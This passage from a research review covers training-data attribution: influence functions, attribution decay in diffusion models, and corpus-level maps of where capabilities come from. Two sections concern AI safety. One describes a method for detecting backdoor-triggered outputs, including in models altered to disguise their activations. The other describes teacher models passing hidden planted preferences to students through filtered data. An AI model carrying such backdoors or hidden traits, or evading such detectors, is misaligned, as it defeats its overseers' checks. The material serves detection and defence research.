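The controlled split can't answer this question for facts. When the researchers removed a fact, they also removed sentences that named only one entity, unless that entity appeared in at least 30,000 sentences. But they counted such a sentence as a miss when it appeared in the top ten, so some of the apparent errors were sentences that had been removed before the model lost the fact.

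In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of indirect examples on grammar learning. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, each from a different initialisation. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they used EK-FAC to rank the sentences by influence and selected the 60,000 most influential that did not contain the pattern. They then removed these sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained from scratch.

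Their behaviour measure uses the margin m, which is the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one:

loss = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

As with an ordinary classification loss, uncertain cases get more weight than confident ones. A pair with a margin of 0 (no preference either way) gets about ten times the weight of a pair with a margin of 3.

In all five models and for all 15 patterns, removing the indirect evidence reduced accuracy on separate test pairs more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency did. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. It was also larger than the loss from removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25. The effect was specific to each pattern, since removing a pattern's own evidence lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another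 pattern's evidence lowered it by 0.3.

The selected sentences often had some of the relevant structure. One test sentence was "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". The indirect evidence for this pattern included "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the reflexive but not the clause between the subject and the verb. Across the 11 patterns where the researchers could make the comparison, the indirect evidence met the structural conditions a median of 4.7 times as often as random sentences did. Its word overlap with the queries was only 1.15 to 1.33 times that of random sentences.

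These results are strong evidence that indirect examples can be real causes, at least as a group, but they don't show that each of the 60,000 sentences mattered. The researchers also didn't check by hand how many sentences containing the pattern their filters had missed.

For the five patterns with enough direct examples, removing 60,000 of these examples did less damage than removing the indirect evidence. But Dai and colleagues chose the direct examples at random and the indirect ones for their high influence. A fair comparison would remove the most influential direct examples.

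The largest losses generally occurred for patterns that the models had barely learned. Accuracy on one pattern was 31% before anything was removed, below the 50% expected from guessing. In such cases the model's preferences may depend on incidental features of the sentences, such as which words are common. Removing the training sentences that favour the correct version would then make the model more likely to prefer the incorrect one, even if it had never learned the grammar. The test pairs came from the same templates as the queries used for scoring, so they share many of these features.

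### What would establish the source of a behaviour

The two grammar studies complement each other. Sindlinger and colleagues' split shows that a body of data contains the source of a behaviour, but not which sentences in it mattered. Dai and colleagues' removal test shows that the selected sentences had an effect, but their relevance is harder to judge because the researchers could select any sentence that lacked the pattern. Applying both tests to facts would show whether sentences that name only one of a fact's two entities help a model learn it. A researcher could remove the most influential of these sentences, keep every sentence that names both entities, and compare the result with removing the same number of random sentences about the same entity.

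Such a test requires near-identical queries, because an ordinary query mixes the property of interest with its topic, wording and format. Sindlinger and colleagues found that ranking by the correct version alone was much less precise than ranking by the contrast for reflexives and negative polarity items, but worked about as well for the other patterns and for facts. Outside a controlled test, someone explaining a model's output may have to construct a suitable alternative, and the choice will affect the result.

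BM25's performance on facts and reflexives confirms that text search should be one of the controls. When BM25 and the influence method select different sentences, researchers should remove each set in a separate training run, as Dai and colleagues did.

The test also needs several seeds, which should vary both the data order and the initial parameters. Dai and colleagues varied only the initial parameters. A claim that models generally learn a behaviour from certain data has to hold across training orders, although an explanation of a single model doesn't.

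### When an example mattered

An example's effect can also change within a single training run. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied a small network that learns the features of plants and animals. It first separates animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. Early in training, giving the dog example more weight helps the network learn about sparrows, because both are animals. Once the network begins to separate mammals from birds, giving that example more weight makes the network's predictions for sparrows worse.

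The researchers measured this with Bayesian influence, which is minus the covariance between two losses across a cloud of models near the current one. During a transition, some models in the cloud are still in the old state and others have reached the new one. If a fraction p are in the old state, the transition adds this term to the covariance:

p(1 − p) × (fall in first loss) × (fall in second loss)

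Suppose the move to the new state lowers the dog's loss by 2 and the sparrow's by 1. With p = 0.5, the term is 0.5 and contributes −0.5 to the influence. The negative sign means that extra weight on the dog lowers the sparrow's loss. With p = 0.95, the contribution is only about −0.1, so influence peaks near the middle of the transition. If a later transition lowers the dog's loss by 2 but raises the sparrow's by 0.4, the contribution at the midpoint is +0.2, and the influence can change sign.

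Lee and colleagues checked this by retraining without the dog example and comparing losses throughout training. The results followed the same pattern as the Bayesian estimates. Briefly removing an example did the most damage when its influence was at its peak. They also report that language models show sudden changes in influence that match known stages of development, but the retraining evidence comes from the small network.

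A score calculated from the final model can therefore be misleading about how the model learned something. An example may be scored as harmful even though it taught the model a distinction that later learning depended on. This is another reason to be cautious about fact tracing with a single checkpoint.

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, follow influence through training without choosing a query. They measure how far an update Δ moves the current parameters θ towards the final parameters θ*:

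contribution = ‖θ* − θ‖² − ‖θ* − (θ + Δ)‖² = 2Δᵀ(θ* − θ) − ‖Δ‖²

If a model with one parameter is at 0 and will finish at 4, an update of +1 reduces the squared distance from 16 to 9, a contribution of 7. An update of −1 increases it to 25, a contribution of −9.

The researchers applied this to 18 versions of Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They used saved checkpoints to estimate how much individual examples contributed. Literature tended to contribute more early in training, while science and technology became more important later. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, almost no examples had negative contributions in the first half of training, but 8% to 10% did near the end.

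The early results are less certain because the checkpoints reflect individual updates less accurately then. In the smallest model, the estimated contributions correlated with more exact calculations at 0.62 early in training and 0.95 later. The calculation for single examples also assumes plain gradient descent instead of an optimiser such as Adam.

Even an exact contribution score would not explain a particular ability. Parameters can move a long way in flat directions with little effect on behaviour, and in Li and colleagues' experiments, harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved a model equally far. Training without any literature would also produce different final parameters, and the contribution scores don't predict what that model could do. Nishida and colleagues' measure is better suited to describing the course of a training run than to identifying the source of a behaviour.

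### Shared influence and shared mechanisms

Researchers sometimes treat high influence between two inputs as a sign that the model processes them the same way. This is a claim about the model's internal mechanism, and it can be useful even when the training data are unknown.

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use it to detect outputs produced in an unusual way, for instance by a backdoor. A defender has the trained model and a small set of trusted examples on which it behaves normally. The method then takes three steps:

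1. Sample many slightly different versions of the model's parameters, as in Bayesian influence.
2. Record how the loss changes on each trusted example and on the new input. The correct answer for the new input is unknown, so the method uses the model's own prediction as the label.
3. Calculate the correlations between these changes, and flag the input if they are weak.

For a normal picture of an aeroplane, the loss should rise and fall with the losses on trusted pictures of aeroplanes. The correlation should be weaker for a picture that the model classifies as an aeroplane only because of a hidden trigger. The researchers argue that a well-hidden backdoor must depend mainly on directions in which parameters can change without affecting normal predictions, since otherwise it would reduce ordinary accuracy and someone would notice.

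The method worked well on planted backdoors. Across seven attacks and four image datasets, it averaged 0.93 out of 1 on a measure of defence effectiveness, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. In language models, it consistently had at least a 98% chance of ranking a backdoored input as more suspicious than a normal one. It also worked on models altered to disguise their activations, a change that defeats many detectors.

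A weak correlation doesn't show what the unusual mechanism is, or whether it is harmful. The method also separates out images that differ from the trusted set, and many of those could be harmless. Lyons Keenan and colleagues treat their evidence on anomalies other than backdoors as preliminary. Natural faults may be harder to detect because they may share more of the model's normal processing than a planted trigger does.

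A strong correlation also does not show that the model learned one input from the other, because the trusted examples may never have been in the training data. Claims about data and claims about mechanisms therefore need different experiments. For example, pretraining a model without the documents that explain how to calculate a slope would test whether the original model learned to solve slope problems from them. Even if the retrained model failed, that would not show that the original model follows the steps the documents describe. To test that, a researcher would have to find where the original model represents each step, change those internal values, and check whether the answer changes as the formula predicts.

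## What if no single example is responsible for a behaviour?

Explaining a behaviour by leave-one-out effects assumes that its causes can be found one at a time. This assumption fails when examples teach something only in combination. It also fails when several examples teach the same thing, because removing one leaves the others to teach it. The standard formula introduces its own errors when applied to groups, but in these cases adding up individual effects would give the wrong answer even if a researcher measured each one exactly by retraining.

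### Duplicates and combinations

Suppose θ measures how strongly a model links a person's name to a city, and only two documents, which are identical, mention the link. Each document adds a loss of ½(1 − θ)², and a small penalty of ½ × 0.1 × θ² pulls θ towards zero. Training on both documents gives θ = 2/2.1 = 0.95, training on one gives 1/1.1 = 0.91, and training on neither gives 0. Removing either document lowers θ by only 0.04, but removing both lowers it by 0.95.

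A behaviour can depend on a combination of examples. Suppose a classifier looks for cows in photographs. It adds a cow weight if there is a cow and three times a grass weight if there is grass, because grass fills most of a typical picture. Of the weights that fit the data, training chooses those with the smallest sum of squares. If the only training photograph shows a cow on grass, with a target score of 1, the grass weight is 0.3 and the cow weight is 0.1, so a cow on a beach scores only 0.1. Adding a photograph of empty grass, with a target of 0, forces the grass weight to zero. The cow weight then rises to 1, and so does the score for the cow on the beach.

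| Training examples | Effect of removing the first | Effect of removing the second | Sum | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical documents | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| Cow on grass and empty grass | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

The sum is less than a tenth of the true effect for the duplicates and almost twice the true effect for the photographs. The measured effect also depends on whether the researcher removes examples or adds them. Someone who started with no data and added one photograph at a time would measure an effect of 0.1 for the cow on grass and 0 for the empty grass, and might discard a picture that the classifier needs.

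In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found such combinations in small models. Data that had little effect on its own changed the model's behaviour once it was mixed with clean, contrasting data. Checking each part of a dataset separately can therefore miss a problem that appears only in the mixture.

### Adding a term for pairs

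One response is to keep the individual scores and add a correction for how examples interact. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, do this by including the curvature of the behaviour measure f. Write uᵢ = H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, θ₀) for each example in a group S, and u_S for the sum of these vectors. With N training examples, the estimated effect of removing the group is

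change in f ≈ (1/N) ∇f(θ₀)ᵀ u_S + (1/2N²) u_Sᵀ H_f u_S

The first term is the usual sum of influence estimates. The second term expands into a contribution uᵢᵀ H_f uⱼ for every pair of examples in the group, where H_f is the Hessian of the behaviour measure. Adding a group instead of removing it changes the sign of the first term but not the second.

Suppose a one-parameter model is at θ = 4 and the query loss is ½(5 − θ)², which is 0.5. Adding either of two identical examples would raise θ by 0.5. The slope of the loss is −1, so the ordinary estimate is that each example lowers the loss by 0.5 and the two together lower it by 1, twice the whole loss. The new formula gives a change of −1 + ½ × 1² = −0.5, which is correct for a move to θ = 5. The first example added lowers the loss by 0.375 and the second by only 0.125.

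Heo and colleagues prove that, for logistic regression, similar inputs with the same label are partly redundant, while similar inputs with different labels help more together than separately. This fits the photographs above, since a second photograph of a cow on grass would add little, but the photograph of empty grass changes what the classifier learns from the first cow photograph.

Heo and colleagues tested the formula on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a small image network. They built groups of similar examples, for which ordinary sums are least accurate, and retrained from scratch without each group. The pair term gave the highest rank correlation with the true effects in all six cases, up to 0.67 higher than the ordinary sum.

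The correction is only partial because it doesn't alter the estimated change in the parameters. For the two identical documents, the influence function predicts that removing both would lower θ by 0.045, but θ actually falls by 0.95. If the behaviour measure is the loss ½(1 − θ)², the pair term raises the predicted increase in loss from 0.002 to 0.003, but the true increase is 0.50. A Newton step would be exact here, but correcting the parameter change is harder in neural networks. Heo and colleagues found that an earlier method for doing so was unstable, and that combining it with theirs either made little difference or worsened the rankings.

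The pair term did better at selecting data. Choosing the examples with the highest individual scores tends to select many similar examples. On handwritten digits, this rule chose from only a few classes and did worse than random selection. Heo and colleagues instead chose one example at a time, penalising any that overlapped with those already chosen, much as OPUS does. For each of seven tasks, they used this method to pick 5% of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows four of the tasks, which test school maths, algebra, common sense and reading. RDS+ and NV-Embed choose examples whose text resembles the task.

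| Selection method | GSM8K | AQuA | HellaSwag | SQuAD | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.8 | 24.7 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 63.0 |
| Ordinary influence function | 19.4 | 20.6 | 48.7 | 76.9 | 57.3 |
| LESS | 41.8 | 8.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 61.2 |
| RDS+ | 58.4 | 24.7 | 52.2 | 57.6 | 61.1 |
| NV-Embed | 58.0 | 8.4 | 53.9 | 76.5 | 61.8 |
| Influence with pair term | 52.7 | 30.9 | 63.4 | 79.9 | 66.9 |

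With the pair term, the selected data beat random data on all seven tasks, averaged over five seeds. This is stronger evidence than most results on data selection, where gains of a point or two could be noise. The ordinary influence function used the same pipeline without the pair term, so the difference of almost ten points comes from that term. However, a developer could also get a more varied selection by skipping near-copies in the ordinary ranking, and the comparison doesn't include that simpler rule.

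### Attribution decay

In a very large dataset, examples may overlap so much that no single one matters to a given output. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, tested this on diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. For each generated image, they measured the counterfactual radius, which is the largest change that omitting any one unit of training data could cause when the noise and prompt stay the same. A unit could be one image, all the pictures of one person, or all the works of one artist.

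Dai and Gifford avoid retraining once for every unit by training several diffusion models on different parts of the data and averaging their predictions. Each unit gets its own code of 0s and 1s, which determines which component models train on it. With four components, artist A might have the code 1100 and artist B the code 1010. To delete A, they drop components 1 and 2, the only ones trained on A's work. B's influence remains because component 3 was trained on B's work.

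Each code is different but has the same number of 1s, so deleting one unit never completely deletes another. Twenty components with ten 1s in each code are enough for 184,756 units, so there are far fewer models to train than deletions to study.

In MIT's *When AI art has no author*, Gifford calls this the first exact method for efficient deletion at large scale. It is exact in the sense that the remaining components were never trained on the deleted unit. The result differs from the model that retraining would produce, because deleting A also removes one of the two components trained on B. This side effect probably makes the images change more, so a small radius is still good evidence that the model didn't depend on the deleted unit.

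The researchers trained 24 of these ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven datasets. The average radius fell as the datasets grew, whether they compared pixels or used a separate model to compare the images' content. The decline followed a power law, in which each doubling of the dataset shrinks the radius by about the same proportion. The fit was closer for pixels (R² = 0.85) than for content (R² = 0.59). The radius also fell when the researchers deleted all of a person's or artist's images instead of single images.

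One image from a model trained on 1,336 artworks most resembled *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Deleting Campin's work changed the image considerably. An image from a model trained on 50,000 artworks most resembled a landscape by Thomas Jones, but deleting all of Jones's work barely changed the image.

To check that the ensembles weren't causing the effect, Dai and Gifford retrained ordinary diffusion models 1,280 times, each time leaving out one digit from a dataset of 256 or 1,024, and again found a smaller radius for the larger dataset. They also tested whether one image matters less only because it is a smaller share of a larger dataset. They divided the data into 96 units at every size, so that each deletion removed the same share, and the radius still fell as the dataset grew from 256 to 8,192 images.

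They then tested the common practice of attributing a generated image to the training image it most resembles. If deleting that image's unit leaves the attribution unchanged, the attribution was wrong. Let p₁ be how often this happens, and p₂ how often the attribution stays the same after deleting a random unit. The false attribution rate is p₁/p₂, so values of 0.6 and 0.8 would give a rate of 75%. The rate rose almost steadily with dataset size. This is evidence against attribution by similarity, but it doesn't directly test influence estimates.

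### What attribution decay implies

Dai and Gifford conclude that attributing an output to a single image, person or artist is practically impossible for today's diffusion models. Their evidence is strong for datasets of up to about 160,000 images, but commercial models may use around a billion, and the check with ordinary models covered only 1,024. Only one experiment, which used images made of black and white pixels, could detect complete independence. In it, only 14 of 3,731 generated images stayed exactly the same whatever the researchers deleted. The conclusion therefore depends on treating small changes as unimportant.

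The result also does not apply to every image. Dai and Gifford point out that even models trained on about a billion images sometimes reproduce a training image almost exactly, at a rate of around one in a million. Such a copy may well depend on a single source.

Attribution decay also doesn't show that the data as a whole was unimportant. Deleting any one artist's work may leave an image unchanged, but deleting every artist's work would leave the model nothing to learn from. The researchers warn that a developer with a large enough training set could use this gap to deny that an image depends on copyrighted work. The same problem arises if a company pays for data according to leave-one-out effects. It would value the two identical documents at 0.04 each, although together they are worth 0.95. Averaging each document's effect with and without its twin present gives about 0.48 each, which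 adds up to the full amount. With thousands of overlapping works, the average would have to include very small subsets of the data, because a random half would still contain many substitutes.

The researchers suggest that redundancy in the data causes the decay, in which case other kinds of model should show it too. This is plausible for widely shared patterns, such as a general style of writing, but they tested only diffusion models. A language model might still depend on one document for a fact that appears nowhere else. Researchers could test the explanation by removing duplicates from a dataset, which should make outputs easier to attribute if redundancy is the cause.

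### Scoring regions of a corpus

Another response is to estimate influence for groups of documents rather than individual ones. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) studied which kinds of training documents support social reasoning in OLMo3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*. They used TrackStar to score about 5.7 million documents from the model's training data. They then sorted the documents into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as question-and-answer forums or technical documentation, and averaged the scores in each of the 576 combinations.

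Averaging helps because document scores are noisy. If a region's true average is 0.05 and each score has noise with a standard deviation of 1, the effect is almost impossible to detect from a single document. With 10,000 documents, the most that Matlin and colleagues took from any region, the average has a standard error of 0.01 and the effect is clear. This holds only if the errors are independent. If TrackStar consistently scores a certain format too high, averaging won't remove the error.

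Averaging doesn't solve the problem of duplicates either, because the average of many small effects is still small, even if removing the whole region would do a lot of damage. An average also doesn't reflect how common a type of document is, so a rare region with a high average may contribute less in total than a common one with a low average.

The researchers compared four multiple-choice tests. SocialIQA covers everyday social situations, ARC-Challenge covers school science, and two parts of MMLU test knowledge of social science and of science, technology and maths. Documents about literature and social life had a positive average influence on SocialIQA and a negative one on the other three tests. Technical documentation was the most helpful format for those three. The 576 scores for SocialIQA had correlations of at most 0.22 with the scores for the other tests, whose scores were much more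 similar to one another.

Some of the map is hard to interpret. The region with the most influence on SocialIQA combined literature with customer support, and its average influence was 16 standard deviations above the mean for all regions. Its influence on both parts of MMLU was strongly negative. Pages about book orders might contain useful conversations between people, but the region could also contain few documents, or its documents could share an odd feature of formatting. Someone would have to read the documents and remove them to find out.

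To test the scores, Matlin and colleagues made the model unlearn the most influential documents within a topic and compared the damage with that from unlearning the same number of random documents from that topic. The shared topic makes this a demanding control.

| Test | Did unlearning influential documents do more damage than unlearning random ones? |
|---|---|
| SocialIQA | Yes, clearly |
| MMLU, science and maths | Weak evidence |
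| MMLU, social science | No significant difference |
| ARC-Challenge | No, slightly less damage |

The researchers call this partial causal validation, which is a fair description of the SocialIQA result but overstates the results on the other tests. They also report that the advantage over random documents held for two other open models. However, the map of helpful regions differed for each model and its training data, so it describes a particular corpus more than social reasoning in general.

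The comparison is also better evidence for the ranking of documents within a topic than for the map of topics. To test whether literature matters more than software for social reasoning, a researcher would have to remove equal amounts of each and compare the effects. Unlearning is an imperfect substitute for retraining. The scores came from the instruction-tuned version of OLMo3-7B, while the unlearning used the base version.

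### A trait that no document shows

A topic map can't help when a behaviour's cause is unrelated to any topic. This can happen in distillation, where a developer trains one model, the student, on answers written by another, the teacher. The student may pick up the teacher's unwanted habits even after the developer filters out every answer that shows them. Engels and Nanda studied such habits, including confusion about the date, in a version of Google's Gemini (*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, 2026). For some habits, they found small sets of prompts where replacing the teacher's answers with another model's removed the habit, but deleting the prompts did not.

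That difference makes sense if the student can also learn the habit from the remaining data. Deleting a few examples leaves many others that have the same effect, as with the two identical documents. Replacing their answers also trains the student against the habit, much as images of empty grass trained the classifier to ignore the background.

Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in *GhostBusters*, studied the problem in November 2026 with an existing testbed called Phantom Transfer, where the cause is known. Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a machine-written summary of their work, gives the details. Gemma 3 12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters, was both teacher and student. The teacher was told to like one of four things (Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the United Kingdom) and then answered ordinary requests. Students trained on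 the answers acquired the preference even though obvious references to it had been removed. Each of the 4,000 answers had a clean counterpart, written without the hidden preference.

Rosser and colleagues first tried to identify the trait without being told what it was. Their method, GradDiff, labelled what it found in the data. For the four preferences, the labels were US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling. These are good clues, but a developer would still have to infer from "British spelling" that the student had come to favour the United Kingdom.

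They then tried to remove a known trait with SwapMagic, a method based on MAGIC that selects answers to replace with their clean twins. In Li and colleagues' specification, the change to the data is now a swap instead of a removal, which can produce a different ranking. Suppose removing answer A would weaken the trait by 3 and adding its twin would do nothing, while removing answer B would weaken it by 1 and adding its twin would weaken it by another 4. A would rank first for removal, but B would rank first for swapping because its swap would weaken the trait by 5 in total, compared with 3 for A.

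The table shows how often the student mentioned the preferred subject after the researchers replaced 1% of the answers, as reported by Barlark.

| How the answers were chosen | Mention rate |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 63% |
| Random choice | 61% |
| Language-model judge | 54% |
| MAGIC | 37% |
| SwapMagic | 31% |

Replacing 40 well-chosen answers halved the mention rate. This is one of the clearest cases where influence estimates work better than a language model that reads each example and, as one would expect, it involves data whose effect isn't visible in the text. Adding clean answers can help by itself, but it helped very little in the random control, so the choice of answers explains most of the reduction.

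The result doesn't show that those 40 answers caused the trait, because their clean twins might have counteracted the other 3,960. Adding the 40 twins without removing anything would help separate the two explanations.

A reverse test gives more direct evidence that the examples interact. When the researchers started with clean data and swapped in a random half of the teacher's biased answers, the student never mentioned the subject. Using all the biased answers gave a rate of 63%, so half of them should have produced roughly half that rate if they had contributed independently. When SwapMagic chose the half, the rate was 66%, slightly higher than with all of them. Individual scores can therefore help choose a group even when their sum would badly mispredict the group's effect.

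The method would be hard to use outside the laboratory. Ordinary training data doesn't include a matching clean version of every answer, and the calculations took a lot of time and computing power. Removing a trait also requires knowing what it is. According to Barlark, the researchers themselves call Phantom Transfer an unrealistically favourable test. The traits were deliberately planted, and success on 4,000 answers doesn't show that the method would find an accidental trait in a large company's training data.

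### Testing a claim about a group

Researchers who claim that a group of examples causes a behaviour should test the whole group together. Removing the examples one at a time would make duplicates seem to have no effect, and could count the effect of a combination twice. Researchers should also search the rest of the data for near-copies, because a group can appear unimportant only because its substitutes are still there. They can test whether the group is sufficient to produce the behaviour by training on it without those substitutes, and whether it is necessary by removing it.

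The controls should be random groups of the same size and kind. Two groups with equal numbers of documents can differ greatly in length, topic or quality, and removing the longer or better one may do more damage for reasons unrelated to the claim. Matlin and colleagues controlled for topic by comparing within topics, and the grammar study that removed indirect evidence matched sentence length and word frequency. When an intervention replaces data, as in *GhostBusters*, the random control should receive the same replacements.

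The result should also hold when the data is grouped differently. Suppose removing literature lowers a model's score on SocialIQA. If literature contains more dialogue than other topics, the loss of dialogue could explain the drop. The researcher could then remove literature without dialogue in one run and dialogue from other topics in another, and see which removal lowers the score. This is usually practical because there are few groups. Testing 24 topics by retraining a small model takes only 24 runs per seed.
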